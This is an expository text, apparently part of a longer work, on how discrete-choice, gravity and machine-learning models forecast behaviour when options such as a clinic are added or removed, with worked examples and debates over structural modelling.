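To forecast choices when a clinic D opens, the analyst multiplies D's measured attributes, such as its distance from each patient's home and its expected waiting time, by weights estimated from the existing clinics. The sum of these products gives all of V_D except D's alternative-specific constant.

The analyst finds the constants for clinics A, B and C by working backwards from their shares. If B attracts more patients than its location and waiting times would suggest, its constant is high. D has no share to work from, so the analyst has to guess its constant, for example by using the constant of the most similar clinic or the average.

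The guess about D's constant can matter more than everything else in the forecast. Suppose D matches B on every measured attribute. If it also has B's constant, exp(V_D) is 1.5 and D gets 1.5 / 6.5, or 23 percent of the town. That share rises to 45 percent if D's constant is one unit higher and falls to 10 percent if it is one unit lower. One unit is only slightly more than the gap in utility between A and C. Forecasters of rail travel in the San Francisco Bay Area also had to choose a constant for a service nobody had used.

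Forecasting a closure also requires an assumption about constants, although a milder one. Analysts nearly always keep the old constants for the smaller choice set. Chang and colleagues point out that if constants could change with every set, the model could fit any choices, including those that violate utility maximisation. For a set nobody has observed, the constants "must be chosen a priori by the researcher".

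A new option also adds a new independent error, which gives each person another chance to find something they like. Logit estimates of how much consumers gain from new products therefore tend to look too high. Gandhi and Nevo discuss Amil Petrin's study of the minivan, in which the estimated gain fell once he allowed tastes to vary. They trace the problem mainly to the logit's poor prediction of what people would have bought without minivans. An analyst who has observed shares before and after a launch can adjust the constants to match them, which removes most of this error. A forecaster working before the launch can't do this because there are no post-launch shares to match.

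### Prices and unmeasured quality

The estimated weight on price can also be biased by what economists call *price endogeneity*. Sellers know things about their products that the analyst does not, such as how good a drink tastes or how well known a brand is, and they charge more for the better ones. The analyst sees expensive products selling well and concludes that people hardly mind high prices. The forecast will then understate how many customers a product loses when its price rises.

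Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes developed the standard treatment in a 1995 study of car prices. Their model is a mixed logit in which each product has an unmeasured quality in each market. The analyst starts with a guess about how widely tastes vary and finds the average utilities that reproduce every product's market share exactly. Subtracting the effects of price and measured attributes leaves the unmeasured qualities. The analyst then checks whether these are correlated with *instruments*, which are variables that affect prices or competition but should be unrelated to unmeasured quality. Examples are changes in production costs and the attributes of rival products. If the unmeasured qualities are correlated with the instruments, the analyst revises the guess and tries again.

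The analyst needs the instruments to estimate substitution as well as the effect of price, because the model fits the shares perfectly at any guess of its parameters. Gandhi and Nevo show this with 100 simulated products spread along a line, most of them near the middle. The products in the middle have lower shares. This could be because shoppers dislike travelling, which would make neighbouring products compete for the same customers, or because the middle products are worse. For any assumed travel cost, some set of product qualities reproduces the shares. At the true travel cost of 2, quality is unrelated to location. If the analyst assumes a cost of zero, the middle products appear worse than the rest, and at a cost of 4 they appear better.

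We can therefore infer the travel cost by assuming that quality is unrelated to location. If, say, the best producers all chose the middle, the assumption would be false and the forecast would be wrong.

Weak instruments can make estimates very uncertain. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) reports estimates for ten soft drinks in 50 market areas, without cost data to use as price instruments. The price coefficient was −13.5 in a plain logit and −44.1 in a mixed logit that allowed tastes for sugar and caffeine to vary. The two models also used different instruments based on product attributes, so the variation in tastes may not explain the whole gap. Both coefficients were of borderline statistical significance.

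### Data that reveal substitution

The two towns with different groups have identical shares, but their patients would respond differently to a small change at C. Suppose the waiting time there rises slightly and all patients mind this equally. About 47 percent of the patients who leave C would go to A in the town with groups of (80, 10, 10) and (20, 50, 30), compared with about 84 percent in the town with (60, 5, 35) and (40, 55, 5). An authority that had recorded the effects of such a change could choose between the forecasts of 58.7 and 67.2 percent for the closure. It would still rely on the logit formula within each group to extrapolate from a slightly longer wait to closing the clinic.

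*Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (2025) uses similar changes on a larger scale. It uses differences in how products respond to market-wide shocks to estimate how much tastes for an attribute vary, provided the shocks vary enough.

Differences between people can also help predict where C's patients will go. If older patients use both B and C much more than younger ones do, the authority has some evidence that C's patients will move to B, even though no clinic has changed. In slides published by the FTC, a US competition regulator, Berry explains that individual records can reveal substitution without the instruments based on rival products that he and his colleagues used for cars. The analyst still needs instruments for price. Individual records also capture only differences related to something recorded, such as age or income. If C's patients share a preference for its doctors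 that is unrelated to these characteristics, Gandhi and Nevo's analysis implies that choices from a single market will not reveal it without a further assumption.

Changes in the choice set itself provide the most direct evidence, as the temporary clinic closures did. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) shows that if people face every possible choice set, for reasons unrelated to their tastes, the analyst can recover all substitution patterns. The data seldom include every choice set, and some pairs of products may never appear together.

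## Statistical forecasts without utility, and the rule each uses for a new choice set

A health authority that prefers not to make assumptions about tastes can look for patterns in its records and use them to forecast choices. It then needs a rule for what happens to those patterns when clinic C closes or a clinic D opens. Some statistical methods include such a rule, but with others the analyst has to add one, and the forecast can depend heavily on it.

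### Old shares and past changes

The simplest forecast is that next year's shares will be the same as this year's, with 50 percent of patients at A, 30 at B and 20 at C. If A's share has been rising by a point a year, the authority can extend the trend to 51 percent. Transport planners once used a similar method for whole cities, multiplying each flow in a table of trips by the growth they expected at its origin and destination. These calculations don't account for which options are open, so if C closes, the first forecast still assigns it 20 percent of patients until someone reallocates them.

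A forecaster can also assume that a change will have the same effect as a similar earlier one. If C closed for a month last year and A's share rose to 58 percent, the authority can forecast 58 percent for the permanent closure without any theory of why people moved. It could likewise forecast 45 percent if A's share had fallen to that level, although no random utility model allows A's share to fall when C is removed.

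Copying gets harder when the earlier change happened somewhere else. Suppose a clinic closed in another town and 70 percent of its patients went to the remaining clinic that was both largest and nearest. In the authority's own town, A is the largest clinic, but B is the nearest to C. A's share will rise to 64 percent if the patients in the other town chose by size, but only to 56 percent if they chose by distance. The other town's records fit both explanations, and its patients may also have different tastes.

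### Gravity models

Gravity models describe each place by its size and by how hard it is to reach, which is enough to deal with some new choice sets. A common version for commuting is

T_ij = a_i × b_j × O_i × D_j × exp(−β × c_ij)

Here T_ij is the number of trips from zone i to zone j, O_i is the number that start in i, D_j is the number that end in j, and c_ij is the time or money the journey takes. With a larger β, the number of trips falls faster as c_ij rises. The factors a_i and b_j make the predictions add up to the known totals for each zone.

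The authority doesn't know how many patients each clinic will have, so it would replace the clinic totals with a measure of size. Suppose it divides each clinic's number of doctors by the travel time. A has six doctors and is ten minutes from one neighbourhood, B has six and is 20 minutes away, and C has two and is 20 minutes away. The results are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the clinics get 60, 30 and 10 percent of the neighbourhood's patients. If C closes, A's share rises to 0.6 / 0.9, or 66.7 percent. If D then opens ten minutes away with six doctors, A and D get 40 percent each and B gets 20. Within the neighbourhood the model satisfies IIA, because A gets twice as many patients as B whichever other clinics are open. The ratio for the whole town can change, since travel times differ between neighbourhoods.

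The formula cannot by itself predict how many people would use a new way of travelling, because T_ij counts trips between two places regardless of how people make them. A planner can represent a rail line as a lower cost of travel between the zones it serves, and the formula then predicts more trips between them, but not how many of them are by train. McFadden complained in Access Magazine that it was very hard to get a relevant answer from a gravity model about a new rail system or even a rerouted bus. He also objected that adding up trips by zone throws away useful details about individuals, such as whether a car was available when somebody had to travel. Planners can add a separate formula that divides the trips between car, bus and train, but the forecast for the new line then comes from the added formula.

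### Predicting a label from a fixed list

Machine learning studies usually treat a choice as a *classification* problem, in which the computer learns from past cases to give each new case one label from a fixed list. For the authority, the cases are patients and the labels are clinics. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Mode-Switching Behavior Under a Mobility-on-Demand Transit System* (2019) distinguishes hard classification, which gives only a label, from soft classification, which gives a probability for every label. Most of the earlier work it cites used hard classification, which can forecast shares badly. With no information to tell patients apart, a hard classifier would predict A for all of them, although only half use it. Averaging the probabilities from a soft classifier would give the correct shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

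In *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) used several standard classifiers to forecast where patients would go after natural disasters closed six American hospitals. The simplest was a *decision tree*, which Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017) describe in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* as a set of if-then statements. The computer splits patients into two groups, for example by age, then splits those groups again, each time choosing the split that most reduces its prediction errors. The predicted probability that a patient will use a hospital is the share of past patients in the same final group who used it.

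Combinations of trees tend to predict better than single trees. A *random forest* fits many trees to resampled versions of the data, considers a random selection of variables at each split, and averages the results. *Gradient boosting* builds trees one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. In *Evaluating the Determinants of Mode Choice Using Statistical and Machine Learning Techniques* (2024), a study of travel in Bengaluru, an option's probability in the random forest is the fraction of trees that predict it. The boosting method converts a score for each option into probabilities with the softmax formula.

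Raval and colleagues also used a *penalised regression*, a logit with a penalty on the size of its coefficients that sets many of them to exactly zero. The analyst can therefore start with a great many candidate variables, and the fitting procedure selects among them. Their candidate variables combined each hospital with pairs of patient characteristics, such as a particular postcode and a heart condition, and the fitted model kept about a thousand of them in the two largest data sets.

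### What happens when a label disappears

These classifiers have no input for whether a clinic is open, so they still predict that some patients will use C after it closes. The usual remedy, which Raval and colleagues used for their hospitals, is to renormalise each patient's probabilities proportionally.

For a tree, this amounts to assuming IIA within each final group, which means that C's patients would divide between A and B in the same proportions as the group's other patients. Suppose a tree divides the town into two equal groups, where the shares of A, B and C are 80, 10 and 10 percent in one and 20, 50 and 30 percent in the other. Its forecast for A without C is 58.7 percent. A separate logit for each group makes the same assumption and gives the same forecast. Removing C's patients from the data and recalculating the shares for the same groups also gives 58.7 percent, because the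 ratio of A's patients to B's in each group is unchanged.

Smaller groups make this assumption more believable, because C's patients are then compared with people more like themselves. But if a group is so small that all its members used C, the other hospitals' probabilities are all zero and can't be scaled up. In the study by Raval and colleagues, one of the trees gave 538 patients a 100 percent chance of using the hospital that closed. The researchers needed another rule for these patients, so they used the average probabilities of other patients from the same postcode and month.

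A random forest's forecast for a choice set without C depends on whether C is removed before or after the trees are averaged. Suppose one tree puts a patient in a group where A, B and C have shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and another puts the same patient in a group where the shares are 20, 50 and 30 percent. Averaging the trees, then removing C and rescaling, gives A a probability of 62.5 percent. Removing C and rescaling within each tree, then averaging, gives 58.7 percent. The two calculations give the same forecast while C is open, so the old records can't show which is better.

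A good fit is not much of a safeguard here either, because the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, uses only the probability that a model gave to the option each person chose. Suppose a patient chose C, and one model had given A, B and C probabilities of 40, 10 and 50 percent while another had given them 10, 40 and 50. Both models score the same for this patient, but once C closes and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100 percent, the first gives A an 80 percent chance and the second gives it 20. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar log-likelihoods can spread probability across the options very differently.

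### Adding an option that has no label

If clinic D opens, a classifier trained on choices among clinics A, B and C has no output for it. More records from those clinics won't help, because none of them is labelled D. An analyst can assume a share for D and scale the others down, but the classifier doesn't estimate that share.

One way around this is to collect hypothetical choices. The Swissmetro survey, a standard data set in transport research, asked people to choose between rail, car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro. A classifier can learn the Swissmetro label from their answers even though nobody had ridden the line, but its forecasts then depend on people doing what they said they would.

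The other way is to train a model on the options' attributes, as when an analyst uses a logit to score D from its distance and waiting time. A neural network can also score options this way, whether or not anyone interprets the score as a utility. The penalised regression that Raval and colleagues used has the form of a logit, but all its variables are specific to named hospitals, so it cannot score a new one. Their conventional logit included travel times, which would supply part of a new hospital's score but not its alternative-specific constant.

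A model that can score D may still score it inaccurately. A decision tree fitted only to waiting times of five days or more will treat a wait of one day exactly like a wait of five. A straight line fitted to the same data will extend the trend below five days, and may overstate the effect of the shorter wait.

### Using the whole menu as an input

A model can also include the choice set among its inputs, so that A's score depends on what else is open. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) describes a version in which each option's presence raises or lowers the scores of the others:

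score of i in S = u_i + the sum of e_ji over every other option j in S

The number e_ji is the effect on option i of having j available. The softmax formula then turns the options' scores into probabilities. If all the effects are zero, the model is the multinomial logit.

Suppose C's presence adds ln 2 to A's score, which doubles A's weight when the score is exponentiated, and has no effect on B's. With all three clinics open, the weights are 5, 3 and 2, which match the observed shares. When C closes, A's weight falls to 2.5 and its share to 2.5 / 5.5, or 45.5 percent. The model can forecast that A will lose patients when a competitor closes, as if C had been a decoy that made A look good. But this version and the ordinary logit fit the authority's records equally well. To estimate the effect of C's presence, the authority needs choices made both with and without C, from patients whose tastes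 are otherwise comparable. With ten options there would be 90 such effects, one for each option's effect on each of the others.

Neural networks can model more complicated interactions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) mentions one that takes the range of products on offer and a customer's past purchases as context, and another approach whose forecast doesn't depend on the order in which the options are listed. If these networks represent products by their attributes, they can forecast choices from any menu, including one with a product that has never been sold. But if every menu in the training data contained C, the forecast for a menu without C depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

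### Pretrained models

A *tabular foundation model*, such as TabPFN or Mitra, is a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables. An analyst gives it a table of past choices and some new cases, and it predicts the choices in the new cases without further training.

Liu and Zhang explain why these models are poorly suited to raw choice data. The models treat each row of a table as a separate case. If a row describes clinic A only by its distance and waiting time, closing clinic C doesn't change the row, so the prediction for A doesn't change either. Liu and Zhang rewrite the table so that each row also identifies the person choosing and either describes the competing options or compares two of them. In their tests on yogurt purchases, information about the person improved accuracy much more than information about the choice set did. They still recommend conventional models for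 counterfactual analysis.

Other researchers give the model one row for each choice, with columns for every option's attributes and availability. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, did this with the Swissmetro survey, in which some people lacked some of the options. On 253 test rows with a missing option, Mitra gave the missing option an average probability of 0.2 percent and TabPFN 0.06 percent. Deleting those probabilities and rescaling the rest fixed the error without changing the models' accuracy. The errors were small, but the models' data included many examples of people choosing without that option, which an authority closing a clinic for the first time would not have.

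Language models accept a description of the choice in words, so they can respond to almost any list of options. Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025, is a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In one test, they added a third option to a task that had two options in the training data, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well. This test changed the choice set, but choosing between simple sources of points in a laboratory is very different from choosing a clinic.

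Researchers have also asked general-purpose language models to answer surveys as if they were consumers. Liu and Zhang report that in early work, from 2023, estimates of willingness to pay based on the models' answers were sometimes close to those from human surveys but often inaccurate, and occasionally had the wrong sign. They also cite a 2025 finding that changing the prompt or the model can greatly alter the estimates, so the estimates need to be checked against real choices.

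### What the benchmarks compare

Most published comparisons favour machine learning, but few of them change the choice set. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues found 28 studies that applied machine learning to choice data. About half aimed mainly to compare its performance with that of conventional models, and most of these reported that machine learning predicted new observations better. The comparison was usually with multinomial logit, which mixed logit also generally outperforms, so it was unclear how much of the advantage would remain against a stronger model.

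Wang and colleagues made their comparison harder by testing on people absent from the training data. Mitra correctly predicted 69.8 percent of choices in the Swissmetro survey, against 64.8 percent for the logit. For trips in London, Mitra was correct for 73.8 percent and the logit for 71.7 percent. But the people in the test chose from the same kinds of choice set as those in the training data.

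Wang and colleagues also raised the cost of one option at a time by 10 percent and recalculated its share. In 4 of 14 cases, the pretrained models predicted that the more expensive option would become more popular. For example, when driving's cost rose, Mitra predicted that its share of London trips would increase by about one percentage point, while the logit predicted a fall of 0.3 points. The logit could not have predicted an increase because the researchers had required its cost coefficient to be negative. Nobody observed choices at the higher prices, so the test can reveal implausible forecasts but does not show that the logit's were accurate.

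Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, tested learning methods on simulated people whose decision rules they knew. Some rules maximised a utility with some random error. Under another, the person compared the options on the most important attribute and moved to the next only if the difference was too small to notice. The more flexible learning methods generally predicted choices better than a logistic regression. But every choice was between two options, and the attributes of the test options came from the same range as those in the training data. The results don't show whether a method that had learned one of these rules from pairs could predict a choice among three.

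### The logit formula without utility

Both approaches can use the same equation. According to *The early origins of the logit model* (2004), the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst probably invented the logistic curve in 1838 to describe population growth. Statisticians later used it for many kinds of outcomes, and in 1969 the econometrician Henri Theil published a version for more than two outcomes. Brathwaite and colleagues note that David Cox had introduced a nearly equivalent statistical model in 1966. They quote McFadden's opinion that his version received more attention because of "the direct connection that I provided to consumer theory".

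The geographer Alan Wilson derived the formula in 1967 by counting. Four patients can divide equally between two clinics in six ways but can all go to the first clinic in only one, so an equal division is the best guess if nothing else is known. Wilson looked for the table of trips that could come about in the most ways, given the number of trips starting and ending in each zone and the total cost of travel. This gives the gravity model with exp(−β × c_ij) in it. *Discrete choice theory, information theory and the multinomial logit and gravity models* (1983) proves that this model is identical to a multinomial logit for the joint choice of origin and destination, and that both approaches give the same estimates from the same data. It concludes that any behavioural content comes from the variables and level of detail the analyst chooses, not from the form of the model.

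The two derivations give the same formula and fit the old records equally well, but they can suggest different forecasts for a new choice set. Suppose three equally good clinics are 10, 20 and 30 minutes from a village, and each extra ten minutes halves a clinic's weight in the formula. The weights are 4, 2 and 1, so the nearest clinic has 57.1 percent of patients and the average journey takes 15.7 minutes. If the farthest clinic closes, an analyst who keeps β fixed forecasts that the nearest clinic's share will rise to 66.7 percent. Wilson's method instead takes the total cost of travel, measured here in minutes, as given. An analyst who kept the average journey at 15.7 minutes would have to forecast more patients at the clinic 20 minutes away, and the nearest clinic's share would fall to 42.9 percent.

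An analyst who interprets β as a taste has a reason to keep it fixed when a clinic closes, because the closure need not change how much people dislike travelling. Gravity modellers generally keep β fixed too, but they need a separate justification, such as evidence that it has been stable in the past.

The utility interpretation also lets the analyst estimate how much worse off the closure leaves patients. If patients were choosing the clinic they liked best, those who travelled 30 minutes had some reason for doing so. The logit then implies that closing their clinic is as bad for the average patient as adding 2.2 minutes to every journey, even though the average journey in the village falls from 15.7 to 13.3 minutes.

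## The argument that utility models predict better when conditions change

A gravity model and a logit can be the same equation with the same estimates. If the logit deserves more trust after a closure, the reason must be that its numbers measure tastes, and that those tastes outlast the old choice set. Jacob Marschak in 1953, Leonid Hurwicz in 1962 and Robert Lucas in 1976 developed this argument, mostly with economic policies such as taxes in mind. Applied to choice sets, it runs as follows:

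1. People's choices result from their tastes and the options open to them.
2. The change alters the options but leaves tastes alone.
3. Analysts can recover tastes from past choices.
4. The new options differ from the old ones only in attributes that people have already weighed up in the data.
5. Therefore a model fitted to the old choices will also predict choices from the new options.

Hurwicz called a relationship *structural* if it stays the same under a given class of interventions. As Heckman stresses in his lecture slides, the class need not include every intervention, and the definition does not depend on particular formulas or estimation methods. Economists now tend to use the word for any explicit economic model. In Hurwicz's sense, even a logit based on economic theory is not structural for clinic closures if its weights change when a clinic closes.

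### Objections to the premises

Many people use the clinic their parents used, or the one their doctor names, without comparing their options. A random utility model can still represent much of this behaviour. A patient who always goes to the nearest clinic acts like someone who ranks clinics by distance, and will go to the next nearest if that one closes. If a doctor decides, the ranking is the doctor's. But some rules depend on which options are available. Someone who always takes the middle-priced clinic has no fixed ranking, so removing a clinic they would not have chosen can change which one they pick.

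Lucas's objection concerns the claim that only the options change. In 1976 economists were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models described people's decision rules, and that the best rule depends on what people expect, which a new policy can alter. For example, households that know an income tax surcharge is temporary will spend a larger share of their remaining income. A forecaster who applies the usual ratio of spending to income will predict too large a fall in spending.

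The same thing could happen with clinics. If C shuts for a month, its patients may put up with B, which is nearer, but if C shuts for good, they may register at A. Their choices during the temporary closure would then be a poor guide to their choices after a permanent one, even though their tastes are the same in both cases.

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how decision rules vary with policy. He thought this could work only where people understood the new policy, for instance because the government had announced and discussed it. His criticism therefore favours models of tastes over models of habits, provided that analysts can separate tastes from expectations. But Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, wrote that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and that the evidence for Lucas's explanation of the instability was controversial.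 Structural models have done better in some cases, such as a school reform in Boston, where Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, found that re-estimating tastes afterwards did not significantly improve the forecasts.

Recovering tastes from past choices is also difficult, because different tastes can produce the same choices. The three clinics' shares fit any pattern of second choices, so an analyst who wants a single answer has to add assumptions. Heckman points out that no data can test assumptions that are only just strong enough to give a single answer, because other assumptions would fit the same data equally well and give a different one. The rival nested logits for the clinics fit the same shares but gave different answers. Economists can collect more informative data, such as second choices, or look for forecasts that don't require knowing most of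 people's tastes.

Sometimes the new option has an attribute that nobody has encountered. Suppose clinic D will offer video appointments, which no clinic in town has tried. In 1971 Kelvin Lancaster proposed treating new goods as new bundles of old characteristics, so a video appointment might count as a visit with no journey. Thomas Domencich and McFadden dealt with unmeasured attributes by assuming that those of new goods are independent draws from the same distribution as those of old goods. This gives a range of plausible values for D's alternative-specific constant. The range doesn't help if patients strongly dislike being diagnosed through a screen, because no existing clinic's constant reflects that. Heckman gives the more extreme example of a government that introduces random taxes where people have never faced uncertainty of that kind, and he considers the effects impossible to forecast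 from data.

Even if all the premises are true, the analyst may estimate tastes with the wrong formula. The argument also does not show that a utility model will predict better than a statistical one. For that to happen, the patterns in the statistical model would have to be less stable than tastes, or its rule for the new choice set worse than the utility model's.

### How much structure a forecast needs

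Marschak thought that some forecasts could be made without a complete model of tastes. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) calls the advice to make only the assumptions that the question requires "Marschak's Maxim". If a government has tried the same policy before in similar conditions, it can look up what happened. If C closes and all other patients stay where they are, the authority needs only the diversion ratio from C to A. It could ask C's patients where they would go, without estimating how much anybody minds travelling.

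Marschak's example was a sales tax that nobody had ever paid. To a shopper, a 10 percent tax on a $2 item is the same as a price of $2.20, so a forecaster can use past price variation to predict how shoppers will react. The forecaster needs an estimate of how demand responds to price and a reason to treat the tax as a price change. If past prices never reached $2.20, the forecaster also has to assume a shape for the demand curve beyond the highest observed price, which Marschak took to be a straight line.

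*Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) discusses a harder case, based on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid parents to keep their children in school. School was already free, so its price did not vary in the data, but the wages that children could earn by working instead did vary.

Suppose a family has 100 pesos a week from other sources and a child who could earn 40, so it has 100 pesos if the child goes to school and 140 if the child works. A school subsidy of 10 pesos raises the first amount to 110. Another family, with 110 pesos from other sources and a child who could earn 30, already faces this choice between 110 and 140. In general, a subsidy of b pesos has the same effect as raising other income by b and lowering the child's wage by b.

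The analyst can therefore fit a regression of school attendance on family income and child wages, using only data from before the programme. If attendance is 60 percent among families like the first and 70 percent among families like the second, the analyst forecasts that the subsidy will raise attendance among the first group by ten percentage points. The regression can have any shape, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate a utility function. The economic model is useful because it identifies which families to compare.

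That comparison depends on strong assumptions. The subsidy must matter to parents only as money, so the forecast would be wrong if the payments also persuaded them that school was important. Families whose children could earn different wages must have similar tastes for schooling. The data must also include enough families like the second one.

Heckman describes a similar shortcut for college. If researchers know how enrolment responds to tuition fees, they can predict its response to a rise in the expected earnings from a degree, even if those earnings have never changed. A gain of $1,000 should have the same effect as a $1,000 cut in the cost. *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* (Attanasio, 2018) also describes situations where estimating one component of a model is enough.

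### The dispute over evidence

By 2010 many economists had abandoned structural models. Heckman recalls that estimates from the 1970s and 1980s of how taxes affect work were sometimes absurd. A 1986 study by Robert LaLonde had also convinced many readers that the usual methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Heckman and Joseph Hotz later found that models which passed tests on data from before the training closely matched the experiment's results. By then, however, many researchers had turned to *design-based* methods, which measure the effect of a particular change through a randomised experiment or an event that resembles one.

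Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, two leading advocates of design-based research, criticised economists who estimate demand and then simulate mergers that haven't happened. In a passage that Pathak and Shi quote, they asked for "evidence showing that the simulation-based approach delivers reasonably accurate predictions". According to an account of their article on the blog The Incidental Economist, they also objected that the simulations typically considered only the loss of a competitor, although a merger can also cut costs, and that it was hard to see which features of the data produced the results. They added that comparisons between simulated mergers and design-based studies of real ones had given mixed results.

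In *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, Nevo and Whinston (2010) called this a "very narrow and dogmatic approach to empirical work" and argued that credible analysis can take many forms. According to Pathak and Shi, they also described a few cases in which researchers had checked merger forecasts against what happened.

Einav and Levin (2010), in *Empirical Industrial Organization*, welcomed experiments but argued that their results are only a starting point. They mentioned research by Igal Hendel and Nevo on shoppers who stock up during discounts. Suppose a shop cuts the price of detergent in randomly chosen weeks and sales double. A permanent cut would raise sales by less, because some of the extra buyers are only stocking up. A model of how people store detergent can connect the two responses, but the experiment alone measures only the first. Einav and Levin conceded that many demand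 studies were "rather thin" in explaining which variation in the data identified their estimates. They supported more studies of past mergers, but doubted that the results of one merger would carry over to another.

These replies show that design-based researchers also need an assumption when they apply a measured effect to a different change. The replies do much less to meet the demand for evidence of accuracy. Eight years later, Pathak and Shi wrote that there were relatively few systematic tests of structural forecasts.

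### Prediction without a theory of the process

The statistician Leo Breiman made the opposite case in 2001. He described two cultures in statistics. One assumes a model of how the data arose, while the other treats that process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on assumed models. If a model describes the process badly, he argued, its estimates describe the model rather than the world. On this view, if the logit is a poor account of how patients choose, its estimated "tastes" may be no more stable than any other number fitted to the records.

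Breiman wanted to judge models by how well they predict new data, which usually come from the same process as the old data. The economist Susan Athey wrote in 2017 that standard machine learning methods rely on a stable environment. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) repeats one of her examples, about hotels. Hotels raise their prices in peak season, so prices tend to be high when hotels are full. A model fitted to such data can accurately estimate how full a hotel is from its published prices. But if the model were used to forecast the effect of a luxury tax on rooms, it would predict that higher prices would fill the hotels.

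Lucas had made a similar point about forecasters who kept their models accurate by adjusting them after a run of errors. This was sensible for predicting the next few months, but a policy that nobody has tried has produced no errors to learn from. He therefore concluded that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could compare policies.

Aboutaleb and colleagues also note that data don't constrain a fitted curve beyond the range of the observations. They see theory's main purpose as justifying restrictions on the curve there, and compare a bending curve with a straight line that slopes downwards, as economists expect demand to do. Theory gives a reason for the downward slope but not for the straightness, which also affects the forecast, so part of what looks like economic theory in such a model is just a convenient formula.

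A logit fitted carelessly to the hotel records would mispredict the effect of the tax in the same way. Utility models also need something to stay constant, in their case the distribution of tastes. Which patterns hold after a given change is an empirical question. A rule such as "patients go to the nearest open clinic" may hold up better after a closure than estimated tastes that happened to fit the old records.

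### Behaving as if they maximised utility

Economists often answer doubts about whether people maximise utility by citing Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman argued that the test of a theory is the accuracy of its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. In his best-known example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he calculates the angles and forces with complicated formulas, although he doesn't. In the same way, a utility model can predict where patients will go even if they don't compare utilities.

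If unrealistic assumptions don't count against a utility model under this defence, plausible ones can't count in its favour, and the model has to be judged against every other forecasting rule on accuracy alone. An analyst who holds that patients only behave *as if* they had fixed rankings can't also argue that a forecast will hold after a closure because the rankings are real and the closure doesn't change them.

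The model also needs to be accurate under the new conditions. The billiard player learned by practice. If he moved to a table with a much slower cloth, a physicist's formulas would probably predict his first few shots badly, because he would still be playing for the old table. Similarly, patients whose habits look like utility maximisation while clinics A, B and C are open may stop behaving that way when C closes.

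### Why a false restriction can improve a forecast

A utility model can forecast well even if its assumptions are wrong, because restrictions make estimates less sensitive to chance. The average squared error of a forecast is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is the gap between the true value and the average forecast over many samples. The *variance* measures how much the forecast changes from one sample to the next. A slightly false restriction adds bias but may reduce the variance by more.

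Suppose 75 percent of C's patients would move to A if C closed. The logit predicts 62.5 percent. If it uses years of records, chance hardly affects that number, so it is wrong by about 12.5 points every time. The authority could instead ask a random sample of C's patients where they would go. If they answer accurately, this method has no bias, but with ten patients the standard error is 13.7 points, so the logit would do slightly better on average. With twelve patients the two do equally well. With 50, the standard error is 6.1 points and the survey is clearly better.

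Helpful restrictions can also come from outside utility theory. Machine learning methods penalise complicated models for the same reason, and Aboutaleb and colleagues explain that this deliberately accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Analysts usually choose the size of the penalty by testing the model on held-out data from the old choice sets. This can balance bias and variance well for those sets, but the same penalty may cause much more bias in a new one.

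### Estimating what people lose

Besides predicting choices, utility models can estimate how much a change harms people, as the logit did for the village that lost its farthest clinic. Even a perfect forecast can't replace this estimate, because three quarters of C's patients might move to A whether they slightly prefer C or would pay a great deal to keep it open. Einav and Levin count welfare estimates among the main advantages of modelling choices explicitly, and note that these estimates have influenced debates about how consumer price indexes should account for new goods.

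Welfare estimates depend more than forecasts do on the assumption that people choose what is best for them. If patients use C out of habit or because they have never heard of A, a model that treats them as maximising utility may still predict their choices. But its welfare estimates would show the closure as a loss even for patients who turn out to be better off at A.

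## When the choice set changes how people choose

Random utility models assume that the mix of rankings in a town stays the same whichever clinics are open. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested this kind of assumption for decades, mostly with gambles and small purchases. In some of their experiments, people's preference between two products depended on which others were offered.

### Decoys and compromises

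Suppose a shop sells two beers, one at $1.80 for a six-pack with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the other at $2.60 with a rating of 70. The shop then adds a third beer at $2.20 with a rating of 40. Nobody should want the third beer, because the $1.80 beer is both cheaper and better. The $2.60 beer is also better than the third, but it costs more. If adding the third beer raises the $1.80 beer's share, marketing researchers call this the *attraction effect*, or decoy effect.

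Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers like these and among products in five other categories. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent when they added a decoy. On average, a decoy raised the share of the product that was better than it in every respect by about nine points. Only 2 percent of choices went to the decoys. This breaks regularity, since adding an option raised the share of an existing one. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The products the decoys favoured had 56 percent of these students' choices with decoys and 53 percent without, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

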